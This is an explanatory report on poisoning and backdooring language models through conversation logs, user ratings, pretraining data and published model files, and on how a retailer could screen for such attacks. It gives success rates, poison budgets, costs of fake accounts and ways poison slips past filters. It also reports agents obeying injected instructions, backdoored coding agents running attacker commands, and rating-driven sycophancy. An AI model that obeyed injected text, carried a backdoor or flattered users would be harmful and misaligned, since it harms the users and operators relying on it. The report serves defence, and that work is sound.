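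The attack's success rate also depended on the trigger and the model. When 5 per cent of the browsing steps were poisoned, a trigger written in ordinary language worked 98 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a random-looking string of similar length. On the shop tasks, 200 poisoned examples produced a success rate of 47 per cent in a model with 3 billion weights and more than 99 per cent in models with 7 to 32 billion, so a larger model is not a defence in itself.

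The attacker doesn't need access to the logs. In another experiment, the researchers hid instructions in the output of a tool while a stronger agent was using it to produce training examples. The agent obeyed, and its mistakes made up 200 of the 4,000 examples in the dataset. The hidden instructions worked on the smaller model 17 per cent of the time before training and every time afterwards. In the browsing version, each log had to pass two checks by other models, which judged whether it made sense, but 1,242 of the 54,000 steps were still poisoned. The effect of such an injection would normally end with the conversation, but training on the log makes it permanent.

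Fine-tuning also raised the share of shop tasks the agent completed from 23 to 44 per cent, so the poisoned data looked like good data. These results support the retailer's decision not to train on its activity logs. If the retailer later gives the assistant tools for issuing refunds or changing addresses, it should also reconsider training on conversations, because those records would then include actions as well as text.

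### Poison spread over several stages

An attacker with access to more than one kind of training data can divide the poison among them. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2 per cent of them, or 0.4 per cent of the whole set) produced an attack success rate above 90 per cent. The team then gave the models preference training on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. When those pairs were clean, the rate dropped to almost zero.

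The backdoor had not gone, however. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the team compared several ways to divide the poison.

| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success rate after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 per cent | None | 0 per cent |
| None | 1.5 per cent | 92.8 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 1 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 60.8 per cent |

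The percentages refer to two different datasets, so they don't add up to a fixed number of records as neatly as the paper implies by describing a shared budget. But 0.5 per cent of the refusals is only about 22 examples, and preference training on clean pairs would have hidden their effect. A second method of preference training first trains a separate model to score replies. With this method, poisoned pairs had almost no effect on their own, but combining them with poisoned refusals restored the backdoor in the larger models, though not in the smallest.

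At the retailer, the same customer can write a conversation and rate it. If the retailer trains on both conversations and ratings, it should add up each customer's contributions to the two datasets, because amounts that look negligible separately might matter together.

The retailer can also download a model that already contains a backdoor. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and Northeastern University, assumes an attacker who fine-tunes an open coding model and publishes the result. When an agent using that model reads the trigger during its work, for example in a search result, it issues a harmful command that its software then runs. The team poisoned two models and tested them in three coding tools with three kinds of harm: leaking data, altering it and making the system unavailable. The attack success rate reached 96.2 per cent.

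Fine-tuning on the poisoned examples made the models worse at coding, so the team added a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. This restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. Some poisoned models even beat the clean original on standard tests, which would encourage people to download them. The attack almost stopped working without examples in which the model's written reasoning acknowledged the trigger, and an outsider who only writes customer messages could hardly supply those. Because the attacker here controls all the training, the success rate is weak evidence of how much poisoned data an outsider would need.

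Microsoft warned about the same risk that month. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) say that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model file can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands.

Such a backdoor can also be introduced during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) poisoned 0.1 per cent of a pretraining collection, trained models on it, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command about 92 per cent of the time when the trigger appeared. The retailer could therefore release a model with a backdoor even if it screened its own conversations perfectly.

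### What attackers could supply to the retailer

For the retailer's 20,000 conversations, 100 poisoned records are 0.5 per cent. A 40 per cent share, as in the Phantom Transfer comparison, would take 8,000. An attacker has to write more than that, since most conversations never reach the training set. The number needed is

N = k/(sr),

where k is the number of poisoned records the attack requires, s the chance that the retailer selects a conversation, and r the chance that the assistant gives the reply the attacker wants.

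That last factor is the largest difference between these experiments and the retailer's system. In most of the experiments, the researchers chose both the question and the answer. A customer writes only the question, and the retailer trains on the assistant's answer. A customer can plant a false refund policy only if they get the assistant to state it and a labeller then marks the reply as correct.

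Suppose the retailer picks a tenth of conversations at random. If the trick always worked and was never caught in labelling, the attacker would have to write 1,000 conversations to get 100 into the training set. That is about 33 a day, which one person with a script and many accounts could manage. If the trick worked one time in ten, the attacker would need 10,000 conversations, or 5 per cent of the month's total, and someone would probably notice. To get 8,000 poisoned records into the training set, the attacker would need 80,000 of the month's 200,000 conversations, even if the trick never failed.

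| Attacker | What they control | 100 records | 8,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with many accounts | Messages, and replies only by trickery | Possible if the trick often works | Unrealistic |
| Worker at an annotation firm | Labels, and replies if the firm corrects them | Easy if they can rewrite replies | Only with a large part of the work |
| Supplier of ready-made conversations | Both sides of each conversation | Easy | Possible if the retailer buys that many |
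| Engineer who prepares the data | Any record, before approval | Easy | Possible, but a comparison with the intake log would show it |
| Someone who can change the assistant's standing instructions | The tone and content of every reply | Easy | Easy |

The last row most closely matches Phantom Transfer, where a hidden instruction shaped the teacher's answers. If an insider changed the assistant's standing instructions for October, the change could influence every reply in the training set, and each record would still match its hash. The manifest should therefore also list the versions of the standing instructions that the assistant was following when it wrote the replies.

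The staff-written examples need particular care because the November run repeats them. Twenty false examples would account for about 100 draws, though repeats may teach a model less than 100 different examples would. If someone swapped the sampling weights, staff-written examples would make up 80 per cent of the draws, enough to cause a broad shift.

Other differences between the experiments and a live system can make an attack harder or easier. The retailer removes duplicates, labels replies and starts each month from the original model, so an attacker has to vary the wording and repeat the work every month. But a customer can try the trigger on the live assistant after each release and adjust the next month's messages, whereas most of these experiments trained on a fixed set of poisoned examples. The retailer can't assume that its set-up is unusually resistant, because small open models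 and adapters are both common in the studies. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor worked with adapters of every size they tried.

The threshold depends heavily on the model, the task and the learning rate, so the retailer should measure its own. An engineer could plant a harmless backdoor in an isolated copy of the November data, such as one that makes the model end its reply with a particular word whenever a customer mentions an invented product. Separate training runs with 25, 50, 100 and 200 planted conversations, each repeated a few times, would show where the behaviour begins. If it began at 50, the retailer could limit how many conversations from one account, payment card or delivery address enter a training run, so that an attacker would have to pose as dozens of unrelated customers to reach 50. The limit should be well below the measured threshold, because the test covers only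 one behaviour and a skilled attacker might need fewer conversations.

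## Training on user ratings and feedback

A customer who tricks the assistant into a false reply normally needs a labeller to mark that reply as correct before the retailer trains on it. When the retailer trains on user ratings, the customer can supply that label by rating the reply highly.

### How a rating changes the weights

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training, uses pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, the software computes a loss,

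L = −log σ(β[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)]), with r(x, y) = log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

and adjusts the weights to make the average loss smaller. The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the conversation up to the reply, y_w the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y. Its weights are θ.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability in a fixed copy of the model from before preference training.
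- r(x, y) is positive if training has made the reply more probable, and negative if it has made it less probable.
- β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the fixed copy. A larger β keeps it closer.
- σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both values of r are 0 and L is log 2, about 0.69. L falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

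The retailer has no such pairs, because each customer sees one reply and presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs only single ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) write its loss for one rating as

L = 1 − σ(fβ[r(x, y) − z]),

where f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z is the average of r over the replies the model would now give to x. A thumbs-up therefore pushes the reply's probability up by more than this average, and a thumbs-down pushes it below.

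Neither formula accounts for whether the reply is true or how the customer obtained it. If a customer tells the assistant to repeat a sentence and then presses thumbs-up, f is 1, and training directly makes that sentence more probable only after the same instruction, which is part of x. But because the model uses the same weights in every conversation, the sentence can also become more probable when someone asks an ordinary question on the same subject.

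### What an ordinary user could change

Hillel and colleagues, in a paper since revised, tested how far such changes carry over. They used two open models with 7 billion weights each, Zephyr-7B-beta and Qwen 2.5-7B, and report their main results for Zephyr. Of the 2,000 examples in the standard training set, 200 (10 per cent) were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The attacker aimed to make the model treat invented animals as real, repeat fake financial news, or write code that skips a security check on web connections.

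To find an upper bound, the researchers first gave the attacker direct access to the training data, which a customer does not have. After KTO training, the model chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of answers to open-ended ones.

In the main experiments, the attacker could only write prompts and rate replies. The prompts sometimes led the model to give the false answer, which the attacker then upvoted. Getting a model to produce the attacker's text was not difficult, as it appeared in 43 per cent of replies from GPT-5, 47 per cent from Qwen and 68 per cent from Zephyr in separate checks. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer after training.

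| Target | Choosing between two answers | Answering an open-ended question |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51 or 65 per cent, depending on the prompts; 5 per cent before training | Mostly the normal answer |
| Fake financial news | 80.7 per cent; 34 per cent before training | Mostly the normal answer |
| Insecure code | 53 per cent | 60 per cent |

Guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent, so a score of 51 per cent suggests that the model had lost its preference for the true answer without gaining much of one for the false answer. On open-ended questions about the animals and the news, the model went back to its normal answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 reached only 16 per cent. The open-ended tests also used a fifth of the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, so the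 type of question may not be the only cause of the difference.

The insecure code result is the most worrying for a live assistant, because people usually ask assistants open-ended questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it knows. A promise of a refund without a return seems more like the insecure code than the invented animals, since any shop assistant model can already write either a promise or a refusal. The study didn't test customer support.

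The attacks barely changed the models' scores on a short test of general knowledge, and adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attacks. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the fake news 73 per cent of the time. This fits the earlier evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

### Lower success rates with preference pairs

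When the team repeated the invented-animals attack with DPO, the figures were 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open-ended questions. The paper calls these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11 per cent is far below the 51 per cent recorded with KTO.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) also found low rates in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, an October study mainly about benchmarks. They trained two models with DPO on preference pairs, 10 per cent of which favoured negative remarks about AI. On new prompts about AI, the share of replies with such remarks rose from 1 to 30 per cent in Pythia-2.8B and from 1 to 7 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. The attacker had more control than a customer would, since the attacker specified both replies in each poisoned pair.

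Yet the models had learned the poisoned pairs almost perfectly. Pythia gave the attacker's reply a higher probability than the rejected one in 6.5 per cent of those pairs before training and 98.7 per cent afterwards. For Qwen, the figure rose from 1.3 to 99.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues offer the possible explanation that DPO raises the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's, but doesn't directly make the preferred reply likely. Suppose training lowers the preferred reply's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the rejected reply's from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. The preferred reply is now five times as probable as the rejected one, but the model gives it half as often as before.

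The targets also differ. Wu and colleagues looked for an unprompted opinion in free text, while most of Hillel and colleagues' high figures come from questions that listed the false answer as an option. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments on refusals showed that preference pairs are not always a weak route for an attacker.

An attack that rarely succeeds in one experiment may also succeed far more often with different poisoned examples. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on different sets of poisoned examples, keeping their number, the trigger and the clean data the same. The attack success rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent, depending on the set. These were backdoor examples, not ratings, but someone who submits ratings can also choose them carefully, so the retailer shouldn't count on DPO as a defence.

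### Honest feedback that changed a model

Ratings can damage a model even when every user is honest. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The changes in the update, including a reward signal from users' ratings, had each looked beneficial. Standard tests of the combined model generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions.

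OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. It later said it would block releases over such behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Training had used the same kind of signal, so a model that had learned to please users would score well. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

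Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the case can't show how much the ratings contributed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. It trained a separate model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a heart reaction, which people leave on about 0.1 per cent of its messages. It then used these predictions as one of three reward signals, alongside helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of a 70-billion-weight model that differed only in how much the hearts counted.

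In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving heart reactions a moderate weight in training raised their rate by 9.7 per cent, and a heavier weight raised it by 28 per cent. But helpfulness and safety scores fell, and too much weight could produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

The predictor also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because users tend not to react well to them. The retailer would have the same problem, since a customer who is correctly told that it is too late to return a coat may press thumbs-down. Training on many such ratings would push the assistant towards promising refunds that the policy doesn't allow. Han and colleagues tried using a simple safety classifier to filter out correct refusals with low scores, but this helped only slightly, so they relied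 on the safety signal to counteract them. The retailer has clearer rules to check against, so it can drop a thumbs-down when staff confirm that the reply followed the returns policy. It can also give ratings less weight than correctness.

### Limits per account and identity checks

Some people abuse feedback deliberately. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute to training, or giving less weight to users who report a lot.

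If the retailer accepts at most five ratings per account each month, an attacker needs 80 accounts to supply 400 ratings, or 10 per cent of the 4,000. *LLM Hypnosis* found effects from fewer ratings, so the table also includes 100 and 200. The table's prices come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which gives the average price of a text-message verification for a fake account. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan.

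| Attacker's ratings | Share of 4,000 | Accounts needed | Cost in the UK | Cost in the US | Cost in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 per cent | 20 | $2.00 | $5.20 | $98.60 |
| 200 | 5 per cent | 40 | $4.00 | $10.40 | $197.20 |
| 400 | 10 per cent | 80 | $8.00 | $20.80 | $394.40 |

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21 per cent of the time and another's worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Even at the 21 per cent rate, a buyer paying for every attempt could verify 80 US accounts for about $100. A determined attacker could therefore get around a limit of five with a phone check, although it will stop a bored customer.

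*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula that helps to compare stronger limits. It was written for Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. Leaving out a set-up cost specific to that site, the attacker pays

C = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action,

where N is the number of ratings, m the limit per account, c_account the price of an account and c_action the cost of each rating. The brackets mean rounding up. Lowering m to one would raise the number of accounts for 400 ratings from 80 to 400, but the US bill would still be only $104.

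Raising c_account works better. If the retailer counted ratings only from customers who had kept an order worth at least $10, an attacker using 80 accounts would have to buy at least $800 in goods. But the retailer would lose ratings from people who ask questions before buying and people who return their purchases, both of whom often need the assistant's help. Checking identity documents would cost the attacker more, but it seems excessive for a thumbs-up button because the retailer would have to collect and protect sensitive documents. The leaderboard study also warns that people may use a service differently if they aren't anonymous.

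The retailer can base the limit on how often honest customers rate replies. The leaderboard study suggests using a point in that distribution, such as the median. A less strict alternative is to count an account's first rating in full, its second as a half, its third as a third, and so on. Five ratings from one account then count as 2.28, so 80 accounts that each give five ratings have the weight of about 183 ratings. An attacker who wants a weight of 400 needs 176 such accounts. The limit should also cover feedback that customers give without pressing a button, such as the follow-up messages that Kleine Buening and colleagues used for training.

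Software can also look for accounts with unusual rating patterns. The leaderboard study's test calculates how likely an honest user would be to cast the same votes as a given user, and flags the least likely 1 per cent. If 3,000 honest customers rated replies, it would wrongly flag about 30 of them. In simulations, the test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model was absent, but missed those who copied the public ranking. With only five ratings per account, the retailer's software would have little evidence. An attacker could also make two of the five ratings look honest, but would then need 134 accounts to submit 400 false ratings.

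Blocking automated accounts helps only if the block is hard to evade. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that its researchers sent 100 automated queries to the live Chatbot Arena site in October 2024 and easily got past its bot detection. The site has since worked on adding logins and stronger checks. The leaderboard study notes that an attacker with enough money could still hire many real people, so these controls make an attack more expensive but don't rule it out.

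### Checking the ratings before training

Delaying the use of ratings gives the retailer time to notice a group of new accounts that all praise the same odd reply. If the retailer waits a month, it can also see whether the customer came back with the same problem, which is a better measure of long-term satisfaction than a thumbs-up on the day. However, the assistant learns more slowly, and the retailer should drop any ratings that are out of date by the time training starts, such as ratings of replies about an old policy.

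It is harder to check whether independent raters agree, because only one customer sees each reply. A second customer can't rate the conversation without reading private messages, so staff would have to review a redacted copy. If two people each spent 30 seconds on every rating, reviewing 4,000 ratings a month would take about 67 hours in total. To save time, they could review only upvoted replies that mention money, deadlines or exceptions to a policy.

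A second review is more useful when it is independent of the first. If each reviewer wrongly approves 10 per cent of false replies, two independent reviewers will both approve 1 per cent. If both rely on the same outdated guide, the figure could be close to 10 per cent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may correlate raters' errors in this way, so that each extra rater adds less information than an independent one would. If one person runs 80 accounts, agreement among them adds no information.

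Removing unreliable raters can change the overall result as well as reduce noise in the ratings. In one analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out the people whose ratings were most inconsistent. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, this reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful. Before excluding a group of raters, the retailer should therefore check which replies would gain or lose approval, and have someone read a sample of them.

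Excluding prompts that dictate the answer deals more directly with the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. Software can compare each upvoted reply with the customer's messages and set the rating aside if the reply repeats a long passage from them or the customer told the assistant what to say. This would have caught the study's prompts, which contained the false answer. It would also reject some honest ratings, such as when a customer pastes in a sentence from the returns policy and asks whether it is still true. An attacker might get around the filter by hinting at the answer over several messages. The retailer should therefore also compare any claim about prices, refunds or deadlines in an upvoted reply with the current help articles, a check that works however the customer obtained the reply.

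Finally, the retailer can test each batch by training one adapter with the new ratings and one without them, then asking both the same fixed questions. It can afford the extra computing, since Hillel and colleagues trained each adapter in under an hour on one high-end graphics processor. Most of the work would be writing the questions and reading the answers. The questions should be mainly open-ended, like those of real customers, with some multiple-choice questions to reveal a shift that doesn't yet appear in ordinary answers. The test can miss false answers on subjects the questions don't cover.

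The retailer gets only 4,000 ratings a month, so it may do better not to train on them at first. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so staff could read low-rated conversations and correct the help articles or write new examples. A false rating would then waste a few minutes of staff time instead of changing the model.

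## Screening a training set for poison

Per-account limits make it harder for one person to add many false records, but they don't stop a patient attacker or apply to an annotation firm or a data supplier. The retailer should therefore also search each finished training set for poison. It can check the text of each record, compare the records with trusted data, or measure how they affect a model.

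### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose 100 of the 20,000 conversations are poisoned. A filter that catches 80 per cent of poisoned conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones removes 80 poisoned conversations and 199 clean ones. Losing 199 clean conversations hardly affects training, but about seven in ten flagged conversations are clean, so a flag alone is weak evidence against the customer who wrote the conversation.

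The filter also leaves 20 poisoned conversations in the training set. Many fine-tuning backdoors in earlier experiments needed 50 to 100 examples, but 20 were enough in one of Souly and colleagues' tests. An attacker who knows the filter's catch rate can submit 500 records to get 100 through.

### Content moderation and quality scores

Content moderation runs each record through a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as violence or fraud, and removes anything in a forbidden category. It needs no clean data for comparison and no knowledge of the attack. However, it catches only obviously harmful text, so it would miss a reply that promises refunds for 90 days instead of 30, which fits no forbidden category.

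Quality-based selection is meant to keep the most useful examples, but it also removes some poison. A model scores each record for qualities such as clear writing, and the developer discards the lowest-scoring records. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tested how much poison survives selection. In the October study, they mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to weaken a model's refusals, with 1,900 clean ones from Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers. They selected the best records with DataMan, a scoring model, and fine-tuned three open chat models on them. Another model then rated the chat models' replies to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

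The team compared plainly harmful examples with harmful examples it had rewritten to score well while still pushing the model towards harmful answers. The table shows the results when selection discarded 90 per cent of the data.

| Model | Rewritten examples that survived, out of 100 | Harm score, clean data only | Harm score, plainly harmful examples added | Harm score, rewritten examples added |
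|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 91 | 1.65 | 1.87 | 3.30 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 91 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 4.01 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 92 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3.43 |

Selection worked well against the plainly harmful examples. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of the data removed 70 of the 100, and discarding the lowest-scoring 90 per cent removed them all. Llama Guard, a moderation model, showed the same pattern, flagging 87 of the plainly harmful examples but only 7 of the rewritten ones. The rewritten examples also survived selection by two other scoring models, QuRater and DEITA, more often than the plainly harmful ones did.

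For Llama2, strict selection made the attack stronger. The harm score was 2.55 without selection, not far above the 2.25 from fine-tuning on clean data alone. It rose to 3.30 when selection removed 90 per cent of the records, probably because 91 of the 200 remaining records were poisoned, which raised the poisoned share from 5 to about 46 per cent.

The retailer also discards nine-tenths of its data when it picks 20,000 conversations from 200,000. If it picked them at random, an attacker would need to write about 1,000 poisoned conversations to get 100 into the training set. If it picked them by quality score and 91 per cent of the poisoned ones survived, as in the study, about 110 would be enough. The second figure is a worst case, because the researchers wrote both sides of each example and could check its score, while a customer writes only the questions. Still, the retailer can avoid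 the problem by drawing conversations at random within each topic and using quality scores only to remove unusable text.

### Language model judges

A language model judge reads each record and decides whether it looks suspicious. It needs written instructions, and it can use context that a moderation classifier does not. At the retailer, for example, it could compare a promised refund with the current returns policy.

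*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025), a study from the London research programme LASR Labs, used a two-pass judge. The judge first looks through the whole dataset for suspicious themes, then reads the records one at a time and flags those that match a theme. The first pass could reveal a pattern that no single record shows, such as an obscure brand recurring in conversations about refunds. But the retailer's conversations total about 8 million tokens, so a judge would probably have to read them in batches. A batch of 1,000 would contain about five of the 100 poisoned conversations, which could easily look like chance.

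The wording of the question matters too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks its judge what a model would learn from many records like the one under review, instead of whether that record is harmful in itself. The retailer could ask whether an assistant trained on many similar conversations would start to break the returns policy.

Some poison gets past both questions. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which researchers had the company's Claude model write training data that passed a safety screen but still made a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers didn't intend. A judge can also follow instructions hidden in the records, so it needs the same precautions as the labelling model.

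### Unusual words and embeddings

Outlier detection flags records that differ from a trusted reference set, such as conversations from an earlier month that staff have checked. The LASR team tried two versions.

The word filter divides each word's frequency in the new data by its frequency in the reference set and flags records that contain words with an extreme ratio. For example, a brand that appears in 100 conversations this month and appeared in only 2 during a reference month of the same size has a ratio of 50.

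The embedding filter finds each record's nearest neighbours in the new data and in the reference set. It flags records that are consistently closer to the new data, because copies of one attack tend to resemble each other more than they resemble anything in the reference set. The team used another clean dataset to set both filters' thresholds so that false alarms would be few.

The thresholds may not carry over to other kinds of data. When the team applied the filters to a clean set of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach refusals, a word filter set to flag 10 per cent of clean records flagged 77.6 per cent of them. The embedding filter flagged 13.6 per cent. A product launch or a winter sale could cause similar false alarms, so the retailer should set the thresholds on its own past conversations, including some from a sale period.

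Poison can be tied to a whole task rather than to an unusual word. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes such an attack on a task that the clean data doesn't cover. Every poisoned answer to that task contains the same name, the same sentence or something from the same category. If the retailer had never trained on questions about gift cards, an attacker could supply all the examples on that topic, and no clean example would contradict them. Counting conversations by topic would reveal the new topic, and staff could then read some of the replies.

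### What these filters caught under realistic limits

In the LASR study, the attacker was an insider who wanted the model to favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The attack had to work during training meant to make answers shorter. The defenders knew the purpose of the training but not what the attacker wanted, and they had to keep false alarms close to zero.

In one type of attack, the model learned from short replies written by a model with the hidden preference. In the other, a grading model rewarded praise of the target, and the attacker added prompts that encouraged the model to mention the target. The table shows the percentage of poisoned records that each filter caught, followed by the percentage of clean records it wrongly flagged. The first two datasets contained no clean records.

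| Attack | Poisoned share | Language model judge | Word filter | Embedding filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, turkeys | 100 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Replies, UK | 100 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Rewards, turkeys | 25 | 19 / 0 | 32 / 1 | 68 / 1 |
| Rewards, UK, new prompts | 25 | 7 / 3 | 11 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| Rewards, UK, prompts from a public dataset | 50 | 23 / 16 | 6 / 3 | 11 / 0 |

No filter was consistently the best, and most caught little of the poison. Deleting a tenth of the records at random removed 7 to 10 per cent of it, as much as several of the filters did.

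The filters did best on the prompts about turkeys, which formed a tight cluster. Turkeys appear in only 0.1 per cent of the ordinary data, compared with 2.2 per cent for the UK. This suggests that an attacker planting a backdoor faces a trade-off. An obscure trigger needs few poisoned examples but stands out from the reference set. A common trigger is harder to spot, but clean examples weaken it.

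Filtering didn't noticeably weaken the attacks that used replies. In the attacks that used rewards, the model's preference for the target usually fell after filtering, but it fell about as much after random deletion, so chance may explain the drop. In their later Phantom Transfer study, Draganov and colleagues found that a word filter and a judge caught every record in an ordinary trigger-word attack but less than 6 per cent of the study's own poison.

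If the best result in the table held for the retailer, the embedding filter would remove 68 of the 100 poisoned conversations and 199 clean ones. At the judge's rates for the new UK prompts, the retailer would lose 597 clean conversations and remove only 7 poisoned ones. Both estimates are rough because at least a quarter of each LASR dataset was poisoned, compared with 0.5 per cent of the retailer's. A smaller group of poisoned records gives a filter less of a pattern to find.

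### Each example's influence on training

Instead of judging a record by its text, the retailer can estimate what the record does to the model. An influence function, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, approximates the effect that adding or dropping one record would have on the model's output, without the cost of retraining. For a training record z and a test example t, the standard estimate is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

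Here L is the loss, which is low when the model makes the recorded answer probable. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how those rates change. A negative result means that giving z slightly more weight in training would make the answer in t more probable. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a language model the software has to use an approximation.

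*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this to models that summarise text. It fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, estimates each record's influence on a set of validation examples, and ranks the records by the size of that influence, whether positive or negative. The top fifth of the ranking contained 87 to 89 per cent of the poison, and the top tenth contained 71 to 73 per cent. A second filter then screens the records in the top fifth by meaning.

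At the retailer, the top fifth would be 4,000 conversations. If the result held there, about 88 of them would be poisoned, or 2.2 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent of the whole set. Reading them at a minute each would take 67 hours, so influence is more useful for choosing which records to put through a slower check. The method also depends on poisoned records having an unusually large effect. An attacker might keep them from ranking high by spreading the effect over many weak examples.

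Influence methods can also help trace unwanted behaviour to the training records responsible. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) does this by starting from a prompt that already produces the behaviour. In one test on 5,000 examples, 5 per cent of them poisoned, methods based on gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that also used the model's internal representations of the text identified the poison with nearly 100 per cent precision. This approach can't screen for an unknown backdoor, because the investigator first needs a prompt that contains the trigger. But if a customer reports a strange promise of a refund, the retailer could use that conversation as the starting point.

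### Voting among models trained on separate subsets

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a defence that works without identifying any poisoned records. It has four steps:

1. Divide the training records into subsets, with each record in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each subset.
3. Give every model the same question and count their answers as votes.
4. Return the answer with the most votes.

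Adding one poisoned record affects one subset, so it can change at most one vote. Let V₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and V₂ the number for the runner-up. Adding or removing k records can't change the result if

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

The 2 is there because each model that switches from the leader to the runner-up reduces the lead by two votes. Suppose 20 models answer a question about returns, and 15 choose 30 days while 5 choose 90. The lead is 10, so the guarantee covers k = 4. An attacker who controlled four of the 15 models could reduce the vote to 11 against 9, but "30 days" would still win. An attacker who controlled five could force a tie.

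The guarantee is cautious because it assumes that a single record can make a model give any answer the attacker wants. The winning answer can still be false, though. If an outdated policy appears throughout the data, all 20 models may agree on it.

Language models complicate the method because a change to one token affects all those that follow. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token before any of them continues. The guarantee for a sentence is then only as strong as the weakest guarantee among its tokens. With 20 models trained on preference pairs, ordinary voting guaranteed roughly the first six tokens of an answer against one changed record, and less than one token on average against nine.

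It is easier to guarantee that an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful sentence, because harmless changes of wording no longer count. This narrower guarantee covered 20 to 25 tokens against one changed record, and 8 or 9 tokens against nine changed records. The retailer could use it to rule out "you don't need to return the item", for example, while letting the wording of ordinary answers vary.

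Ghitu and Wicker also tested the method on an agent that chooses software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 subsets of 100 and used each subset to train an adapter for a model with 1 billion weights. For the median test question, the guarantee covered up to 249 changed records, or 0.5 per cent of the data. The combined models chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the original model. Training took little compute, but answering took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Running the models in parallel would cut the delay but require far more hardware.

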